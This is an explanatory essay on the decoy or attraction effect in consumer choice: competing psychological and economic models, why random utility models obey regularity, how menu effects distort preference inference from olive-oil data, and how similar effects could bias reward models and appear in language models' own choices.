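Most of these models cannot explain why the effect sometimes vanishes or reverses. They represent options only by their attribute values, leaving out where the options appear on the page and the order in which people read them. Trueblood and colleagues propose a framework in which a person compares one pair of options on one attribute at a time. Their simulations produce the attraction effect when people spend longer comparing similar pairs, and the reverse, a repulsion effect, when they spend longer on dissimilar pairs.

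The beer example shows how this could happen. Before any weighting, the target and the competitor each have a net lead of one unit over the decoy, so the advantage goes to the option whose comparison with the decoy gets more time. Trueblood and colleagues manipulated this pattern of attention in experiments with 317 participants and report support for their predictions. They also reanalysed earlier data on presentation order, and their framework could account for its effects. The framework is an advance on the older models because it ties the failures of the effect to something researchers can manipulate.

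### Information in the menu

The theories so far treat the decoy's influence as a by-product of how people decide, but it could instead be a sensible response to uncertainty. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, argued that fully rational consumers can use what is on the market to work out what suits them. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* explains that this argument assumes people are unsure how much they value particular attributes but know better how their tastes compare with other people's, and that they take the menu as evidence of what other people want. For example, a first-time tent buyer who camps about as often as most people might reasonably pick the medium-sized tent.

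Wernerfelt's example was the compromise effect, and his argument applies less easily to decoys. A dominated product should have no informed buyers, so shoppers can learn little from it about other people's tastes. A shopper who has not yet noticed the dominance might take the decoy as a sign that cheap, low-rated beer is popular. Huber and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 1982, but they treated the inference as a mistake. The argument also fails when people know that an experimenter made up the menu, or when other people's tastes are irrelevant, as in judging the area of a rectangle.

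Howes and colleagues make an argument that applies even without a market. Suppose a person knows only that the values of a target T, a competitor C and a decoy D come from the same distribution. The six possible rankings are equally likely, and T beats C in half of them. The person then learns that T is better than D, which leaves three rankings: T–C–D, T–D–C and C–T–D. T beats C in two of these, so the probability that T is better than C rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Choosing T is now the best decision, even though the person has learned nothing new about C.

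People looking at a real menu know more than this, so Howes and colleagues also simulated choices among gambles. Their ideal chooser has a noisy estimate of each gamble's expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the probability of winning it. The chooser can also see, with occasional errors, which prizes and probabilities are larger. When the estimates are noisy, a chooser who uses both kinds of information earns more on average than one who uses only the estimates, and decoys also influence that chooser's decisions. The decoy has no effect when the estimates are perfect.

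With three parameters fitted to Wedell's data, the model's predictions differed from the observed rates by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The model reproduced the shifts with R, F and RF decoys and the lack of a shift with R′. When Howes and colleagues fitted the parameters only to the rate of reversals away from the target, the model still predicted the right pattern, but with larger effects than people showed.

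The benefit also depends on the kinds of options people usually face. If large prizes almost always come with low probabilities, the options have nearly equal expected values and the decoy provides little information. In the simulations, the effect shrank rapidly once the correlation between prize and probability fell below −0.9, and it reversed at −1. The argument therefore depends on some options being better than others.

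Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, varied the difference in expected value between the original options. The decoy effect persisted when one option was worth somewhat more than the other, but disappeared when the difference was large. This fits the rational account, since people can detect a large difference even when their estimates are noisy. But it also fits any theory in which a strong preference outweighs a weak influence.

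### Recent models and the tests that could separate the explanations

Two economic models from 2026 derive the effect from limited attention. Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, assume that people overlook some options, but that noticing one can bring another to mind. Suppose a shopper prefers the target to the competitor but notices the target only 60% of the time. Without a decoy, the shopper chooses the target 60% of the time. Now add a decoy that the shopper notices half the time and that always brings the target to mind. The shopper fails to consider the target only when overlooking both, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The target's share therefore rises to 80%, which violates regularity.

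If the decoy brings the competitor to mind instead, the same model can produce a repulsion effect. This flexibility is a weakness, because the model does not specify which option the decoy will bring to mind. People are also probably more likely to overlook an option in a crowded shop than on a questionnaire that lists three beers.

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, apply limited attention to attributes. In their additive rule, an option gets points for its rank on each attribute, and attributes that get more attention count for more. The RF beer decoy ranks between the original beers on price, so it puts the target two places above the competitor instead of one. The decoy ranks last on quality, so the competitor is still one place above the target on that attribute.

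With attention of 0.6 to price and 0.9 to quality, the competitor leads the target by 40% to 35% without the decoy, and the target leads by 30% to 27.5% with it. In the remaining cases, people choose the decoy or nothing. Basu Mallik and colleagues call this reversal the attraction effect, but the target's share has fallen from 35% to 30%. Under their formula, adding a third option to a two-option menu cannot raise either option's share. The formula therefore explains a change in the ranking but not the violation of regularity that Huber, Payne and Puto reported. It also cannot produce the compromise effect.

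Phantom options, which people can see but not choose, distinguish more sharply between some of the theories. By Howes and colleagues' reasoning, a phantom that dominates the target is evidence that the target is relatively poor, so the target's share should fall. In Li and colleagues' model, the same phantom can bring the target to mind, so its share should rise.

Experiments have found that phantoms can either lower or raise the target's share. Alireza Soltani and colleagues showed people three gambles for eight seconds and then removed one. When the removed gamble dominated the target, the target's share fell. Pettibone and Wedell used consumer products such as computers, and phantoms significantly increased the target's share in four of five placements in one experiment and two of five in another. In the latter, 79 of the 262 participants shifted reliably towards the target, 27 shifted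 away from it, and 156 showed a mixed effect or none. These differences between people suggest that a single mechanism may not explain everyone's choices.

Another test is to remove the decoy and offer the original pair again. *Learning What to Want* (2015) argues that people should keep their new preference if the decoy taught them something lasting about the options, but return to their old one if the menu itself determines the values. The paper cites evidence that researchers can produce context effects repeatedly, which favours the second view. That evidence is weaker against the account of Howes and colleagues, in which the chooser might estimate the values afresh each time. In the 1982 retest, students chose with the decoy first and then without it, and the target's share barely fell. But the result can't show whether they had learned something from the decoy or merely repeated their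 earlier answers.

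## What does the effect imply for utility models and for inferring preferences?

If a decoy raises the target's share above its two-option level, a whole class of models fails for that choice, whichever mechanism is responsible. In a random utility model, each option gets a value from a distribution that does not depend on the menu, and the person chooses the option with the highest value. A two-line proof shows that all such models obey regularity:

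1. Whenever x has the highest value on a menu, it also has the highest value on any smaller menu made by removing other options.
2. The probability that x comes out highest on the larger menu therefore cannot exceed the probability that it does so on the smaller one.

*Random Utility Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same proof in symbols. The proof works for any distribution of values, so it covers both logit and more flexible models such as probit. Logit, a standard tool for analysing choice data, adds an independent random part to each option's fixed utility and so yields Luce's formula. In probit, the random parts can be correlated, so the values of similar options can rise and fall together. This correlation can explain why a near-copy takes most of its choices from the original, but it can never make an added option raise another option's share.

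### Differences between people

Differences in taste cannot reconcile these models with the effect, because averaging over people who all obey regularity cannot produce a violation, as McCausland and colleagues pointed out. This argument assumes that the same mix of people faces both menus, which random assignment ensures apart from chance. In sales data, the mix may differ between menus. For example, if a shop that stocks the decoy also attracts thriftier customers, a cheap target may sell better there even though every customer obeys regularity.

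Unlike regularity, IIA can fail in a group's average choices even when every member obeys it. Suppose half of a group follow Luce's model with values of 8, 2 and 10 for options x, y and z, and the other half follow it with values of 2, 8 and 2.5. When only x and y are available, each gets 50%. When z is added, x gets 28% and y gets 37%, so the odds between them have changed. Mixed tastes alone can therefore explain a violation of IIA in group data, but not a violation of regularity between randomly assigned groups.

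Averaging can also hide violations. Suppose a decoy that nobody picks raises the target's share from 50% to 70% in half of the group and lowers it from 50% to 30% in the other half. The overall share stays at 50%, yet both halves have violated regularity, one in favour of the target and the other in favour of the competitor. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes a similar problem in an analysis of context effects by Liew and colleagues. One cluster of participants showed a strong compromise effect, another favoured one extreme option, and four others favoured the opposite extreme. None of the clusters resembled the average. An average effect of zero, such as the one Trendl and colleagues found for films, therefore does not show that decoys influenced nobody.

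### Which models survive?

The surviving models let the menu affect either the options' values or the person's attention to them.

| Model | What an added option can affect | Can it raise the target's share? |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's model, logit with fixed utilities | Only the number of rivals | No |
| Probit and other random utility models | Only the number of rivals, though similar options may compete more closely | No |
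| General Luce models | Which options the person considers | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' attention model | Which options the person notices | Yes |
| Accumulator models | The comparisons that build up preference | Yes |
| Logit with menu-dependent utilities | The utilities themselves | Yes |

In a general Luce model, people apply Luce's formula only to the options they consider, which can vary from menu to menu. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) notes that such models need not obey regularity. For example, if a decoy leads some people to stop considering the competitor, the target's share can rise.

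Models that imply regularity fail to explain the decoy effect, but they may still be good approximations on menus without dominated options, where McCausland and colleagues found considerable support for regularity. Models that let utilities depend on the menu can accommodate the effect. But if utilities can change freely with every menu, such a model can fit any set of choices and predicts nothing about a new menu. It becomes testable only when a theory restricts how the menu affects utilities.

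### Inferring a preference from the olive-oil data

In a logit model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their utilities. An analyst can therefore use the choice shares that Brendl and colleagues reported to estimate how much more people value one olive-oil bottle than the other.

| Menu | Small bottle | Big bottle | Log-odds of small over big |
|---|---|---|---|
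| Both bottles and the small decoy | 80.1% | 19.9% | 1.39 |
| Both bottles only | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0.30 |
| Both bottles and the big decoy | 30.1% | 69.9% | −0.84 |

An analyst who saw only the menu with the small decoy would conclude that people prefer the small bottle by odds of 4 to 1, while one who saw only the menu with the big decoy would conclude that they prefer the big bottle by 2.3 to 1. The shares behind these odds leave out the few people who chose a decoy, but this does not affect the analysts' conclusions, because in a logit model the odds between two options do not depend on a third.

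A larger sample from a single menu would not reveal the mistake, because a logit that gives each bottle its own utility reproduces the shares on that menu exactly. Pooling the three menus gives log-odds of 0.25, close to the figure without a decoy. But this implies a share of 56% for the small bottle on every menu, which is 24 points too low with the small decoy and 26 points too high with the big one.

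Adding one term lets the model fit the data closely. Suppose the small bottle has a basic advantage of 0.30, and a bottle that dominates a decoy gets a bonus of 1.12. The predicted shares for the small bottle are then about 81%, 57% and 31%, all within a point of the observed ones. The bonus multiplies a bottle's odds by about 3.1, close to the factor of 3.2 that Simonson's coefficients implied for confidential choices, although the products were different. The close fit does not establish that 0.30 is people's true preference, because that interpretation assumes the bonus is a distortion and not part of what people want.

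Pairwise choices alone cannot reveal a violation of regularity, because regularity compares a menu with a larger one that contains it, and no pair contains another pair. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) describe a typical pattern in *Revealed Attention*. A person chooses the competitor over the target, the target over the decoy, and the competitor over the decoy, but picks the target when all three are available. The pairwise choices fit a consistent ranking, with the competitor first, the target second and the decoy last, and only the choice from all three contradicts it.

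Choices from pairs can reveal other failures, such as a person choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a. *Random Utility Models* also derives a triangle inequality for pairs: the probability of choosing a over b plus the probability of choosing b over c must be at least the probability of choosing a over c. But people can satisfy this inequality and still be susceptible to decoys.

### Which menu shows the true preference?

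The small bottle's share is 50 percentage points higher when the menu includes its own decoy than when it includes the big bottle's decoy. If each shopper would always make the same choice from a given menu, at least about half of them would buy the small bottle from the first menu and the big bottle from the second.

In their 2014 reply to critics, Huber, Payne and Puto held that people often construct their preferences while choosing. If so, the shoppers who would switch had no settled preference to infer from their choices, with or without the decoy. That fits the evidence that decoys matter less when people already have a strong preference. But a change in choices does not prove that the underlying values changed. In the model of Howes and colleagues, those values are fixed and a decoy only provides information about them. We cannot tell from choice shares alone whether people are constructing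 a preference or trying to discover one they already have.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to judge what is better for people without determining why they choose as they do. Their rule ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and gives no ranking where choices conflict. For a shopper who switches between the full bottles but never takes a decoy, it ranks each full bottle above its own decoy and leaves the two full bottles unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps so that the rule never overrules a person's choices. They also allow analysts to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but an analyst would first have to know whether a decoy confuses people or helps them.

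Masatlioglu and colleagues showed that Bernheim and Rangel's rule can also give the wrong answer when people overlook options. In their example, a supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each, and a shopper looks only in the first. The shopper likes t best, then x, then z, then y. The supermarket always puts y and z in the first aisle when they are in stock. It cannot fit x in the same aisle as y, and it puts t in the first aisle only if space remains after it has placed everything else. The shopper therefore never buys x while y is available, but does buy y when only x and y are in stock. The rule ranks y above x, although the shopper prefers x.

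Masatlioglu and colleagues instead assume that people choose the best of the options they notice, according to a stable ranking. Their only restriction on attention is that removing an unnoticed option does not change which other options a person notices. If removing an option does change the choice, the person must have noticed it and preferred the option originally chosen. This recovers the right answer in the supermarket:

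- With all four products in stock, the shopper buys z.
- When y sells out, x moves to the first aisle and the shopper buys x. Removing y changed the choice, so the shopper prefers z to y.
- When z sells out too, the shopper buys t. Removing z changed the choice, so the shopper prefers x to z, and therefore x to y.

The same method is much less informative about the attraction effect. If removing the decoy changes the choice from the target to the competitor, this shows only that the person prefers the target to the decoy. The choices don't show whether the person likes the target best but notices it only when the decoy is there, or likes the competitor best but overlooks it when the decoy is there.

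Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding either more evidence, such as eye-tracking, or a stronger assumption, such as that people always notice at least two options. Under that assumption, the choice from the two-option menu shows the true preference, and the decoy causes people to overlook the better option. This gives a definite answer, but it is hard to believe that so many people failed to notice one of three bottles in a photograph. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations, such as people's need for a reason to choose, may be more appropriate in some settings.

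Choosing differently from different menus can also be reasonable. Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, and that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. This sensible rule violates regularity, because adding an apple makes the guest more likely to take the original one.

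Sen's point about unfinished judgement is more relevant to the olive-oil choices, which good manners do not explain. A shopper who cannot decide whether the extra oil is worth the extra money still has to pick a bottle. If the shopper judges neither full bottle to be worse than the other, either is a defensible choice, and a decoy can settle the choice without leading the shopper to an inferior option.

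This defence can be used to excuse almost any choice. If a small bottle beside a small decoy is a different good from the same bottle beside a big decoy, a shopper who picks it in one case but not the other has not reversed a choice. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if analysts treat every feature of a situation as part of the option, each option exists in only one situation, and people's choices offer little guidance about any other. Anyone who defends a menu-dependent choice therefore needs an independent reason why the menu should matter, such as politeness in the case of the apple.

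### Reward models and automated choices

The same inference problem can arise when developers train language models on human judgements. They often ask people which of two replies is better, and use the answers to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. For this they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's formula for two options. If two replies have scores r and s, the probability that a person prefers the first is eʳ/(eʳ + eˢ), so r − s is the log-odds of that preference, as it was for the bottles.

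Pairwise judgements cannot show whether a third reply would have changed the result. If people instead pick the best of several replies and the developer fits Luce's formula to their choices, the scores will include any effect of the menu. An effect as large as the one in the olive-oil experiment could raise a reply's score by about 1.1 points merely because people saw it beside a worse version of itself. This figure is only an illustration, because many differences between replies, such as tone, have no natural scale, and Brendl and colleagues found a repulsion effect with attributes of that kind.

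A developer could let a reply's score depend on the other replies on the menu, just as the dominance bonus makes a bottle's score depend on the other bottles. The scoring model might then predict people's choices better, but the developer would still have to decide which menu's ranking to train the language model on.

In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) tested how AI systems themselves choose. They gave four language models choices among phones, job candidates and other options, and found the decoy effect to be one of six prevalent biases. The phone choices were an imperfect test, because some values in the published template make the third phone, labelled as the decoy, cheaper than the target or give it a longer battery life. If He and Liu used every combination of those values equally often, the target dominated the decoy in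 only three cases out of eight. The models, two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3, also date from 2024.

In a larger test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju found that added options mattered, but not in the way the attraction effect would predict. They studied Jev, an online model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. In the main tasks, Jev had to identify what a customer wanted from a short message. They registered their hypotheses in advance and measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one before and after adding a third label.

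Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 in either direction, after correction for random variation between runs. A label similar to the wrong answer shifted them towards the correct answer by 0.10 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.1. An attraction effect would have shifted them towards the wrong answer. A label similar to the correct answer had no detectable effect on average.

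These results fit Tversky's similarity hypothesis better than the attraction effect, but the added labels were not strictly decoys. Rajput and colleagues chose them for their similarity to one of the original labels, and the labels had no attributes on which one could dominate another. The experiment therefore tested IIA, which Jev violated, but did not directly replicate the 1982 design.

Jev's response to a paraphrase shows that a system can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) without violating regularity. When Rajput and colleagues added a reworded version of the wrong answer, the correct label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's formula predicts a fall to about 49%. Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the original wrong answer, and neither original label's average probability rose.

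Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This almost eliminated the influence of the other options, but choosing the label with the highest probability of a "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than choosing from the full list. For Jev, at least, comparing the options improved the answers even though it made the probabilities depend on the menu.
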